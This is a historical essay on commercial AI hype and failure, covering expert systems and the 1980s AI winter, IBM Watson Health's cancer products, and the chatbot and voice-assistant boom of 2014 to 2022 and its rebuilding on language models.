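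By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each employee cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been less than $9 million, so XCON probably still paid for itself. At the same cost per person, a company that hoped to save $1 million a year could have employed only six before maintenance used up the savings, so DEC's success was a poor guide to what smaller users could expect.

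### Start-ups and Lisp machines

XCON seemed to prove that expert systems saved money, and investors responded. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the early research, cofounded three companies. Peter Hart, who started another, recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week. Large companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems Wall*, an exhibit from 1985 and 1986, put the number of expert systems in industrial use at several hundred, for tasks from canning soup to planning space missions.

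The boom also created a market for specialized computers. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp, and two companies that grew out of MIT sold expensive workstations, known as Lisp machines, with processors designed to run it efficiently. Texas Instruments and Xerox sold Lisp machines too.

Senator's figure of about $1 billion for investment in 1985 can only be rough, partly because people disagreed about what counted as AI. The market research firm INPUT quoted a software manager who joked that people would soon say anything containing a slick algorithm had AI.

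### Government programs and Cyc

Governments spent heavily on AI because they feared falling behind one another. Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed, among other things, to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned for an American national effort like the space shuttle program, presenting the project as a threat to the American economy. Britain responded to the new competition with the Alvey program, and Europe with a joint program called ESPRIT. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

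The US Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions. DARPA promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, the plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

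These programs made AI's funding look more secure than it was. Several governments and many companies were paying, but much of the public money depended on the same belief that Japan was about to use AI to take the lead in computing. If that belief weakened, several funders could lose interest at once.

The most ambitious project was Cyc, which Doug Lenat led at the MCC consortium. Ordinary expert systems each covered one narrow subject, but Lenat wanted to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Haigh credits Cyc with 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Those figures may describe all of MCC, since 400 people would have finished 2,000 person-years of work in five years.

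Cyc never reached the point Lenat had hoped for, partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of everyday knowledge. A private company took over the project in 1994, and Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules.

### Why the boom ended

Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable when a case fell outside their rules. If the computer maker in the example introduced a disk drive that needed two controllers, the program would add only one, and the order would look complete. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes the same weakness in a real product, a Nokia program for designing cables whose rules could not produce enough of the structures that customers needed. Engineers also found its designs awkward to correct by hand, so the program never got beyond limited use.

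Obtaining specialists' knowledge was expensive, and keeping it current could be even harder. Nokia tried to collect design rules for radio circuits from its experienced engineers. Making a prototype was relatively easy, but maintaining the rules became a problem. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, advised that programming directly in Lisp suited a small body of knowledge that seldom changed, but many businesses could not meet those conditions. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, and a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

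Expert systems did not learn from experience. XCON could process thousands of orders, but it improved only when somebody changed its rules. Harmon (2017), in *Where In the World Are Rules-Based Expert Systems?*, writes that by the end of the 1980s most AI researchers had turned from rules to methods that seemed more likely to learn.

Lisp machines, by contrast, failed because users could run the same kind of software on cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo. The collapse of the Lisp machine market is therefore poor evidence that expert systems did not work.

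The military program was in trouble by 1987. Jack Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing office that year and cut AI research severely, because he did not think AI was the next important technology. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle and then shifted to high-performance computing. The Reagan administration's budget cuts had added to the pressure.

Some benefits of the military program arrived after these cuts. In 1991 the US military used DART, logistics planning software that the program had funded, to prepare for the Gulf War. By some accounts, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. If so, the program may have repaid its cost even though it failed to deliver what it had promised.

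The winter therefore combined several busts with partly separate causes. Cheaper workstations explain the decline of Lisp machines but not DARPA's cuts, and a vehicle that could not drive well did not make a loan-approval program less useful. The shared "AI" name probably helped spread the damage. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, that groups inside companies could no longer expect an association with AI to win them money or respect.

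### What happened to the early systems

The best evidence about whether expert systems lasted comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995), which followed up by telephone on an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

Gill found that the abandoned systems had generally met their technical and economic goals. More important reasons for abandonment were that users did not accept the systems, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

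A survival rate of one third is hard to judge without a comparable figure for ordinary business software, which companies also abandon. Some of the people Gill reached may also have preferred to blame managers rather than their own programs. Still, his results are difficult to reconcile with the view that expert systems simply did not work.

But the managerial problems came partly from the technology. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes how the cosmetics company Mary Kay paid $11,000 for a system that chose packaging for its products. Graduate students built it with just over 40 rules. It shortened the decision process by about four weeks, and nobody reported a packaging flaw in any product developed with it. Then the manager who had championed it left, and the team needed to add new rules. Nobody at the company knew how, so the team stopped using the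 system and went back to its old meetings.

Vedder and colleagues blame management for the system's failure, and training one employee might well have saved it. Yet the company needed a specialist to change a program of about 40 rules. When a technology becomes useless after one or two trained people leave, its failures will often look like management failures.

Nurminen and colleagues followed eight Nokia expert systems developed between 1986 and 1990. They chose applications with long and successful industrial use, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how many expert systems survived, but it does show which parts lasted. In two of the systems, people valued the ordinary software more than the AI. Engineers kept the graphical interface of a radio-circuit program, but its automatic design rules proved too inflexible. Users of a project-planning program mostly arranged tasks by hand,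 even though it could schedule them automatically.

### How deep and how long the winter was

The winter hit suppliers of expert systems before it hit their customers. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review in a trade newsletter that Harmon edited, reported that several software vendors had gone out of business in 1987 and 1988, but that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident. It estimated that combined US sales of mid-sized and mainframe tools for building expert systems rose from $34.5 million in 1988 to about $52 million in 1989.

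The newsletter described its own methods as "less than scientific", and its readers worked in the industry. It had forecast sales of 7,000 mid-sized tools in 1989, but about 4,500 were sold. It predicted that 1990 would be a good year and that the next two would be even better. Thus, more than two years after the date usually given for the start of the winter, someone who followed the market closely could believe that the worst was over. Rising sales were evidence of demand, but they did not prevent the long decline.

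Other measures show how far and for how long AI declined.

| Measure | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | Lowest around 1999, fully recovered in the early 2010s |
| Papers at the main conference on AI in practical use | 30 in 1989 | 16 in 1993 and again in 1994 |
| Turing Awards, computing's highest honor | Two AI researchers in 1994 | None for AI from 1995 to 2010 |
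| Size of the expert-systems market | $4 billion, as predicted | Smaller by roughly a factor of ten |

The market was smaller than predicted, but that does not show that sales fell. Haigh gives no figures for the loss of funding, saying only that nobody wanted to finance start-ups and that research grants became harder to get. He found no evidence that AI courses disappeared from universities or that large numbers of established AI professors left for other areas.

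The leading software companies declined slowly. Of the four that Senator calls the most noticeable, Carnegie Group was bought by a British firm in 1998 and Inference by another company in 1999. Teknowledge stopped operating sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp sold its assets in 2019. None exists today, but each lasted at least a decade after the winter began.

Published reports of working systems also became more common during the supposed collapse. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97% of the papers dated from 1986 or later. This suggests that many companies continued to find uses for expert systems after investors had lost interest. It does not prove that use was still growing in 1993, because publication takes time and few people write papers about systems they have abandoned.

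### What survived under other names

Companies kept using rules but often stopped calling them AI. In the 1990s they called much the same method "business logic", and rule-based automation became important in network security. Some vendors also survived. KMWorld's *Getting answers to questions* describes how the chemicals company Cytec used software from Exsys, a vendor founded in 1983, to help people without special training choose chemicals for processing metals, so that specialists had to handle only unusual cases. IntelliCorp moved into object-oriented programming. Software Memories' *AI memories* describes this as a better fit for its product.

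Despite these survivors, expert systems did not succeed everywhere. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organizations, found that they made very little use of the technology, often for routine jobs.

Researchers also renamed their work. Senator recalls that funding proposals avoided "AI" and used terms such as "decision support" or "machine intelligence". Work on neural networks usually went by "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Because some of the work continued under other names, counts of how often books mention AI exaggerate the decline.

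Some of that work produced better results than the boom had. In the 1970s, IBM began training speech-recognition programs on large amounts of text instead of giving them hand-written rules about language. By the end of the 1990s, products based on this approach could transcribe continuous speech on home computers. Bell Labs trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and commercial check-reading machines began using the technology in 1996. An AI winter can thus last for years without stopping technical progress, although nobody can say how much faster that progress would have been with more money.

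### Why relational databases lasted

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, led to impressive prototypes and earned their inventors Turing Awards. Both reached the market at about the same time, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them as general tools. Relational databases became standard for storing corporate data, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies.

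Companies could fill a database with records they already kept, such as orders and payments, but before they could use an expert-system shell, they had to turn their specialists' knowledge into rules, at great expense. Senator writes that customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their business.

Expert systems were also harder to expand than databases. A clerk could add a thousand customers to a database without changing how it worked, but a thousand new rules might interact with the old ones in ways that only a trained person could find and correct. Database skills were easier to transfer, because a programmer who had learned to use tables at a bank could use them at an airline, while rules for approving loans were useless for booking flights.

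Haigh made the comparison with hindsight, choosing a technology he already knew had succeeded. But some warning signs were visible during the boom. Polit published his account of XCON's maintenance around the end of 1984, when investment was still rising. Potential customers could have read that DEC, which had worked with AI laboratories for years, needed about a year to learn how to maintain a single expert system.

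## IBM Watson Health

IBM spent most of the 2010s trying to turn Watson, which had won a quiz show, into a medical business. The attempt cost billions of dollars and largely failed, while investment in AI as a whole kept rising. The best-known product, which recommended cancer treatments, was more like the expert systems of the 1980s than IBM's advertising suggested.

### How Watson won Jeopardy!

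In the television quiz Jeopardy!, contestants hear a clue and compete to name the thing it describes. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions. Watson filled a room and stored reference works, books and Wikipedia on its disks. It handled each clue in roughly four steps:

1. It worked out what kind of thing the answer should be, such as a person or a city.
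2. It searched its texts for passages that resembled the clue and took possible answers from them.
3. It scored each possible answer on many separate tests, such as whether the dates fit.
4. It combined the scores into one level of confidence, using weights learned from old clues with known answers, and pressed the buzzer if the confidence was high enough.

The method could go badly wrong. Watson answered "Toronto" to a "U.S. Cities" clue about airports. But it had bet only $947 on the clue and still won the match easily.

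David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, told colleagues that the system found word patterns and predicted answers for a trivia game, and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that they listened politely but did little about it, and that Ferrucci recalled that what he told them "wasn't the marketing message."

### What IBM promised

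The day after the victory, IBM advertised that it was "exploring ways to apply Watson skills" to health care, finance, law and academia. That claim was modest, but later ones were bigger. In April 2015, just after the company launched Watson Health as a separate business, IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said in a television interview, "Our moonshot will be the impact we will have on healthcare," and added that it had already started (Slabodkin, 2015, *IBM CEO*). In February 2017 she told a conference that "we can actually transform many parts of healthcare" (Health Data Management, *Healthcare industry leaps into the cognitive era, IBM’s Ginni Rometty says*).

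Most of these promises had no date or number, so nobody can say exactly when they failed. One exception is the claim in HealthTech (2017) that Watson was on a path to "touch 1 billion consumers" by the end of that year. According to IBM figures reported by Lohr, customers used Watson products about 10 million times a month in 2019. At that rate, a billion uses would take more than eight years. Unless "touch" meant something very weak, IBM missed the target by a wide margin.

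### Why the skill did not carry over

IBM worked on two cancer advisers. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed the Oncology Expert Advisor for its own doctors and for others outside the hospital. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold around the world. The medical news site STAT investigated both in 2017, and its *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* describes several obstacles that Watson had not faced in the quiz.

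Medical records were much harder for Watson to read than encyclopedias. They contained acronyms, errors and private shorthand, and Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said her team spent countless hours trying to make Watson extract useful facts from them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that AI systems in general could not cope with ambiguity in medical text at the time and missed subtle clues that a doctor would notice (Strickland, 2019, *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*).

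There was also too little data. Chin pointed out that even 10,000 lung cancer patients is not a large number. If researchers divided them by four stages of disease, ten genetic types and five treatments, they would have 200 groups averaging 50 patients each, which is seldom enough to show which treatment works better. Chin called the lack of a network of hospitals sharing such data a "showstopper".

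Watson for Oncology avoided this problem because it did not learn from patients' outcomes. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it on the treatments they preferred for different kinds of patients. It also searched the medical literature, but only for articles to display beside recommendations that this training had already determined. Like an expert system, it therefore depended on specialists to supply and update its knowledge. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of one conference presentation, and that Watson could not change that fast.

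Sometimes the specialists had no settled answer. STAT's reporters watched three of them and five IBM engineers train the software on bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when the cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The doctors had little evidence, but they chose an answer because the software required one.

When Watson's advice was sound, doctors often already knew it. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. For one 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy that the oncologists had already chosen. A hospital in Thailand added its own guidelines for stomach cancer, and its doctors then saw little point in having Watson repeat them.

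Watson did better at the University of North Carolina, where researchers used it to search thousands of papers for mentions of the gene mutations in a patient's tumor. It sometimes found treatments the doctors might have missed. This was the medical task most like Jeopardy!, since it mainly required finding relevant passages in published text. But the resulting product did not sell well enough, and IBM dropped it at the end of 2020.

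### The MD Anderson audit

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project began with one group of blood diseases, then added five kinds of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later. The hospital had spent about $62 million by the time the project stopped in 2016. IBM received $39 million of that, and the consulting firm PwC received most of the rest.

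University of Texas auditors reported in January 2017 that no doctor was using the system to treat patients and that no other hospital had tried it, according to CIO, a magazine for technology managers. MD Anderson's agreement with IBM prohibited using the system in treatment. The hospital had also replaced its electronic records system, and nobody had adapted Watson to the new one.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as a judgment on the science. IBM emphasized this warning in a statement quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, and added that Watson had reached 90% accuracy in lung cancer. Chin insisted that the system was "a success technically". She told Xconomy, in *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, that it was a research experiment and that the contractors had delivered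 what they owed, though not exactly what the original contracts described.

The audit is therefore strong evidence that four years and $62 million did not produce a working service, but weak evidence about the quality of Watson's advice. Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, blames poor leadership, noting that Chin had no evident experience of running AI or computing projects. Better managers might have controlled the costs and scope, but hospitals do change their records systems, and a medical service that stops working when they do is not ready for use.

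### Agreement with tumor boards

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. In a typical study, a group of cancer specialists called a tumor board chose a treatment for each patient. Researchers entered the same patients' details into Watson, which sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". They usually counted it as agreement if the board's choice was in either of the first two categories.

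*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies from China, India and South Korea, with 2,463 patients. Agreement was 81.5% on the usual definition, for which eight of the studies had suitable data, and 52.7% when only "recommended" treatments counted. The table uses the usual definition. Stage IV means that the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body.

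| Cancer | Patients | Agreement, stages I to III | Agreement, stage IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 890 | 91% | 82% |
| Colorectal | 398 | 91% | 75% |
| Lung | 374 | 63% | 91% |
| Stomach | 107 | 69% | 42% |

Among the 1,738 patients with a full breakdown, the boards chose a treatment Watson advised against in almost 10% of cases and one it did not offer in another 6%. In a study they never published, oncologists at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson only about a third of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

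These figures may partly measure how closely local doctors followed the habits of one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three breast cancer experts chose treatments for American patients. The one who had worked there picked Watson's "recommended" option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it fits Danish and Dutch researchers' complaints that Watson reflected the preferences of a few American doctors.

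A system did not need advanced AI to agree with specialists often. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* lists a study of Oncoguide, a set of decision trees that leads doctors through treatment guidelines. Oncoguide agreed with specialists in 85% of breast cancer cases and 89% of colorectal cancer cases. The patients and hospitals were different, so this does not show that Oncoguide was better than Watson, but Watson's scores were not exceptional.

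More importantly, agreement between Watson and a board of specialists doesn't show whether patients lived longer. Both could be wrong, and Watson could have been right where they disagreed. If they always agreed, a hospital with good specialists would gain only time, though that could still be valuable. S. P. Somashekhar of Manipal Hospitals in India, whose two studies supplied 1,000 of the 2,463 patients, told STAT that his board could discuss only one case in six. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's advice almost every time. Patients there may have had the most to gain from Watson, but their doctors were also the least able to notice its mistakes.

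### Unsafe advice and invented patients

In June 2017 Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that doctors liked the product so much that they would revolt if she took it away. In the same month her deputy chief health officer, Andrew Norden, was telling the division's managers about "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) draws on slides from two of his presentations. In one example, Watson recommended bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

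According to the slides, the software's training was largely to blame. One or two doctors had trained it for each type of cancer, using "synthetic" cases of patients they had made up. There were 635 cases for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many were needed. Yet in 2018 an IBM senior vice president, John Kelly, said that Watson had "ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data".

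Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the bevacizumab recommendation came from a test and that it believed no real patient was involved. It also defended the invented cases by arguing that old records reflect old standards of care. That argument is reasonable, and some outside experts agreed that such cases could work if they resembled real patients. IBM said it had released 11 updates in a year and added national guidelines. The slides contain no report of harm to any patient, which is reassuring but weaker evidence than a study that looked for harm and found none.

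Norden's slides are still the most damaging evidence in the case, because he was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to make the product look worse than it was. He wrote that the design of the agreement studies made "negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". By then IBM was selling the software to hospitals on several continents.

### What IBM spent and recovered

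IBM spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* lists them as Phytel, Explorys, Merge Healthcare and Truven Health Analytics. Truven alone cost $2.6 billion and brought records of 100 million patients. These purchases gave Watson Health substantial sales, but by 2021 it had no profit on revenue of nearly $1 billion, according to MM+M, a medical marketing magazine.

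In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported it was more than $1 billion. If the price was close to that, IBM recovered perhaps a quarter of what it had paid for the acquisitions, not counting years of spending on salaries and advertising.

### A bust, a product failure or bad marketing?

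AI as a whole kept growing, so Watson Health was not a bust for the field. Between Watson's Jeopardy! victory and 2021, IBM's share price fell by more than 10%, while the share prices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which led in AI and cloud computing, rose many times over. Customers and investors evidently did not conclude from Watson that AI in general had failed.

Some people blame IBM's marketing more than its technology. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, said the company's marketing had promised more than its product could do. Selanikio's *The Shaming of Watson* calls some of the criticism "frankly silly" and the medical results promising. The Watson name also outlasted the medical business. In 2021 IBM claimed 40,000 customers for Watson software, much of which automated routine office work. The Allen Institute for AI tested Watson's language tools and found them about as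 good as those of the largest cloud companies.

Marketing explains why the disappointment was so public, but more modest advertising would not have made the records readable or supplied the missing data, so "product failure" is the better description. The case does not support the prediction that one prominent failure will bring on an AI winter, but it is a clear example of promises about AI failing even when a rich company and leading hospitals support them.

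The case also shows that a demonstration can reveal little about a service. In November 2016 an IBM executive showed an audience how Watson could suggest treatments for a cancer patient (Hackett, 2016, *Watch IBM Watson Suggest Treatments for a Cancer Patient*). IBM had ended its support for the MD Anderson system two months earlier. Software can perform well on stage without having to connect to a hospital's records, keep up with new research or save a doctor's time.

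IBM could have started with a smaller project. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, had suggested predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he said. Digital Equipment had taken a similar approach with XCON, which began with a narrow task whose results specialists could check.

### Medical AI in 2025 and 2026

AI has since passed much stricter tests in medicine, mostly on narrower tasks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. The software rated each scan's risk, so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. Hernström and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer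 readings. A follow-up in The Lancet in 2026 found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, so the lighter workload did not seem to cause more missed cases. Radiologists still read every scan, though some people had predicted in the 2010s that AI would replace them.

Large language models have also made it much easier for software to use doctors' notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) evaluates a tool built on an OpenAI model at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked notes during visits and alerted clinicians to possible mistakes. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the study's 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is better evidence than agreement with a tumor board, because the researchers measured whether the software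 improved doctors' decisions. However, OpenAI staff took part in the study, and patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterward.

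## Chatbots and voice assistants, 2014 to 2022

While IBM was selling Watson to hospitals, the largest technology companies were telling the public that people would soon use computers by talking to them. Customers bought hundreds of millions of voice-controlled devices, but used them mostly for alarms, weather and music. The chatbots of 2016 disappointed the companies that had promoted them. From late 2022, programs built on a different principle could hold a conversation about almost anything. The promise failed at first but later largely came true, so the case helps to settle whether a skeptic in 2016 should have doubted the promise, its date, or only the method then available.

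### Intents and slots

Apple added Siri to the iPhone in 2011. Microsoft and Amazon introduced Cortana and Alexa in 2014, and Google Assistant followed in 2016. Their developers, like those of most chatbots at the time, started with a fixed list of things a user might want, called intents, such as setting an alarm or booking a restaurant. Each intent had slots for the details the program needed. The developers then trained a classifier on example sentences for each intent so that it could match new sentences to intents.

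Suppose a user says, "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at seven." A voice assistant turns the sound into text and then goes through four steps.

| Step | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Classify | Scores the sentence against every intent and picks "book restaurant" |
| Fill slots | Restaurant: Luigi's. People: 4. Day: Friday. Time: 7:00 |
| Check | Finds no "morning" or "evening", so it plays a scripted question |
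| Act | Sends the details to a booking service and reads out a scripted confirmation |

Suppose the user says, "Book Luigi's for Friday, or Saturday if my sister's train is late." The classifier may well pick the right intent, but the slot for the day holds only one value, and no slot holds a condition. A crude program books Friday. A more careful one asks which day the user wants, but if the user answers, "It depends on the train," it either apologizes or treats the answer as a request to buy a train ticket.

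The developers could add a slot for conditions and write code to check train times, but the next user would ask for something else. Although the classifier learned from examples, the program could do only what somebody had prepared in advance, which was also the weakness of expert systems. Smart speaker users could not see the list of intents and had to find out by trial what worked, which is probably one reason they kept to a few simple requests.

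### The promises of 2016

On March 30, 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a software developers' conference that conversation could change computing as profoundly as the web or the touchscreen had. Nadella and Myerson (2016) described bots as "like new applications" that people would converse with. In one demonstration, Microsoft's assistant, Cortana, added a hotel's bot to a chat and gave it the city and dates of a trip, and the user booked a room in a few taps.

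The same presentation also reported, less encouragingly, that Cortana was answering a million spoken questions a day, while more than 270 million people were actively using Windows 10, which included it. Even if every question came from Windows 10, that was at most one a day for every 270 users. Many may have typed their questions instead, but few had started talking to their computers.

At its developer conference on April 12, 2016, Facebook opened Messenger, which had 900 million monthly users, to bots (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Facebook Welcomes ‘Chat Bots’ to Its Messenger App*). Harvard's *Facebook Bets Big on Bots with Messenger Platform* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's promise that users would "never have to call 1-800-FLOWERS again", a reference to an American florist.

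Developers responded quickly. Messenger had 11,000 bots in July and more than 30,000 by September, according to The Verge Today, and Facebook later counted more than 33,000. In August, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* reported that more than 30,000 developers were using the company's bot-building tools and said that "bots are the new apps".

These figures measured how easy bots were to build. At one Microsoft event, participants made dozens of bots in less than two days. David Marcus, who ran Messenger, admitted in September that the two weeks Facebook had given its first developers were "probably not" enough to produce anything great. "This is a long journey," he added. Neither Microsoft nor Facebook had given a date by which bots would replace apps.

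### Tay

A week before Nadella's speech, Microsoft had released Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from what people wrote to it on Twitter. Within a day, users had taught it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized two days after the launch. Nadella told the conference that Microsoft was "back to the drawing board". He said its social chatbots in China and Japan were continuing, and the company wanted to learn why they behaved differently.

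Scientific American's *Facebook Messenger Looks to Shed Bot Baggage* explains that Tay was working as designed when it took in bad material and responded to it. A program limited to scripted replies could not have embarrassed Microsoft in this way. Companies therefore had to choose between bots with very limited replies and bots whose replies they could not predict, and a bank or an airline could only risk the first kind.

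### Facebook's M

Facebook's own assistant, M, seemed to avoid that choice. From 2015, a small group of testers could text it almost any request. They used it to buy movie tickets, argue with cable companies and, once, send parrots to a news organization.

People did most of this work. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* reports that the software drafted a reply, and a contractor either approved it or wrote a better one. Facebook hoped the software would learn from these corrections until it no longer needed the contractors. Users could not tell which replies a person had written. Big Medium, summarizing an article by the journalist Tom Simonite, notes that Facebook would not disclose how many workers it employed. Smith (2015) asked in the subtitle of *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff* whether M would cope without human help. David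 Marcus thought it would, saying in November 2015 that Facebook had "a good chance" of offering M widely, "otherwise we wouldn't be doing it".

Facebook's researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant by itself. Cory Weinberg of The Information reported in 2016 that the estimate had grown to many millions. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) puts the number of testers at about 2,000, though Wired had reported 10,000. If 2,000 people each booked one restaurant a week, they would supply about 100,000 examples a year. That would be more than enough under the first estimate, but they would need almost 50 years to supply five million. Facebook could have recruited more testers, but it would have needed more contractors too.

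Opus Research (2017) found that by April 2017 Facebook had reduced the automated part of M to a few "easily scripted tasks", such as suggesting a payment when friends discussed money. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would close the full service on the 19th. It told reporters that the aim had been to find out what people wanted from an assistant, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018). The automated suggestions stayed in Messenger.

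### The 70% failure rate

Accounts of the bot boom often cite a 70% failure rate for Facebook's bots. *Drop it like it's bot*, a 2017 Digiday article about brands losing interest in bots, gave this figure. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of Messenger's first partners, had gone back to email.

The 70% figure came from a report that February in The Information, which described how both the bots and M struggled to fulfill requests without people's help. According to Dice's *Bots*, the report said that bots had managed about 30% of requests during testing. Dice's quotation says they did this "with human agents", presumably a slip for "without". The 70% is therefore the share of test requests for which the software needed a person. Some of those customers presumably still got what they wanted, and the figure doesn't measure how the 33,000 public bots performed.

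Facebook's response is better evidence that the bots could not handle free conversation. In March 2017 it gave them permanent menus and let developers turn off typing. Syd Lawrence, whose company built bots, welcomed the change in The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). He said that "no one wants to talk to a chatbot" and that people preferred pressing buttons. He also said that one customer's bot now did far better than that customer's mobile website at a common task. Lawrence was selling the new kind of bot, but his explanation was plausible because a bot cannot misunderstand a button press.

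### What Amazon lost on Alexa

People liked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, but used it for things that earned no money. According to *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Kanebridge News and based partly on internal documents, Amazon sold its Echo speakers at or below cost and expected to profit when owners shopped by voice. Owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather, and a former senior employee recalled the worry that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer".

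The documents show that Amazon's whole devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, though the article's headline names only Alexa. The business also made Kindles, video doorbells and a home robot that cost over $1 billion to develop. Some of those products were profitable and others were not, so nobody can work out Alexa's share from the total. Fortune (2024) repeated a report that Alexa lost $5 billion in 2022 alone, but the documents don't cover that year.

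The losses lasted so long partly because of how Amazon measured success. It credited each device with "downstream impact", an estimate of what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after buying it. If someone bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's subscription program, the teams behind both devices could each claim part of the subscription. Former employees said the devices team also tended to present the highest figure in each estimated range. Amazon said more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought.

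Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, asked teams to show how they would make a profit without this measure. Fortune (2022) reported in November that Amazon planned to lay off about 10,000 people, mostly in devices and Alexa. A spokesman said the company was "as optimistic about Alexa's future today as we've ever been". OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later.

Microsoft shut down Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and its Windows app in 2023, and shifted its effort to Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's language models.

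Like Watson Health, all these were product failures, because investment in AI as a whole kept growing.

### Assistants built on language models

A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to continue any conversation, so it needs no list of intents and can interpret a sentence that no developer anticipated, including the one about the late train. Developers describe the services it may use, such as a calendar or a booking system, and the model selects which to call and what details to send. The booking system still needs a restaurant, a day and a number of people, but the model can work these out over several turns of conversation, look up the train first, and ask for anything missing.

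Rebuilding the old assistants on this principle took longer than the companies hoped. Amazon's managers called 2024 a "must win" year for Alexa and planned to start charging for a new version that summer. "The technology isn't there, but they have a deadline," said one person who worked on it. Amazon released the new version, Alexa+, to its first American users in 2025. Apple announced a more capable Siri in June 2024, postponed it the following March, and in January 2026 agreed to build its models on Google's Gemini. Google began replacing its own Assistant with Gemini on phones in 2025.

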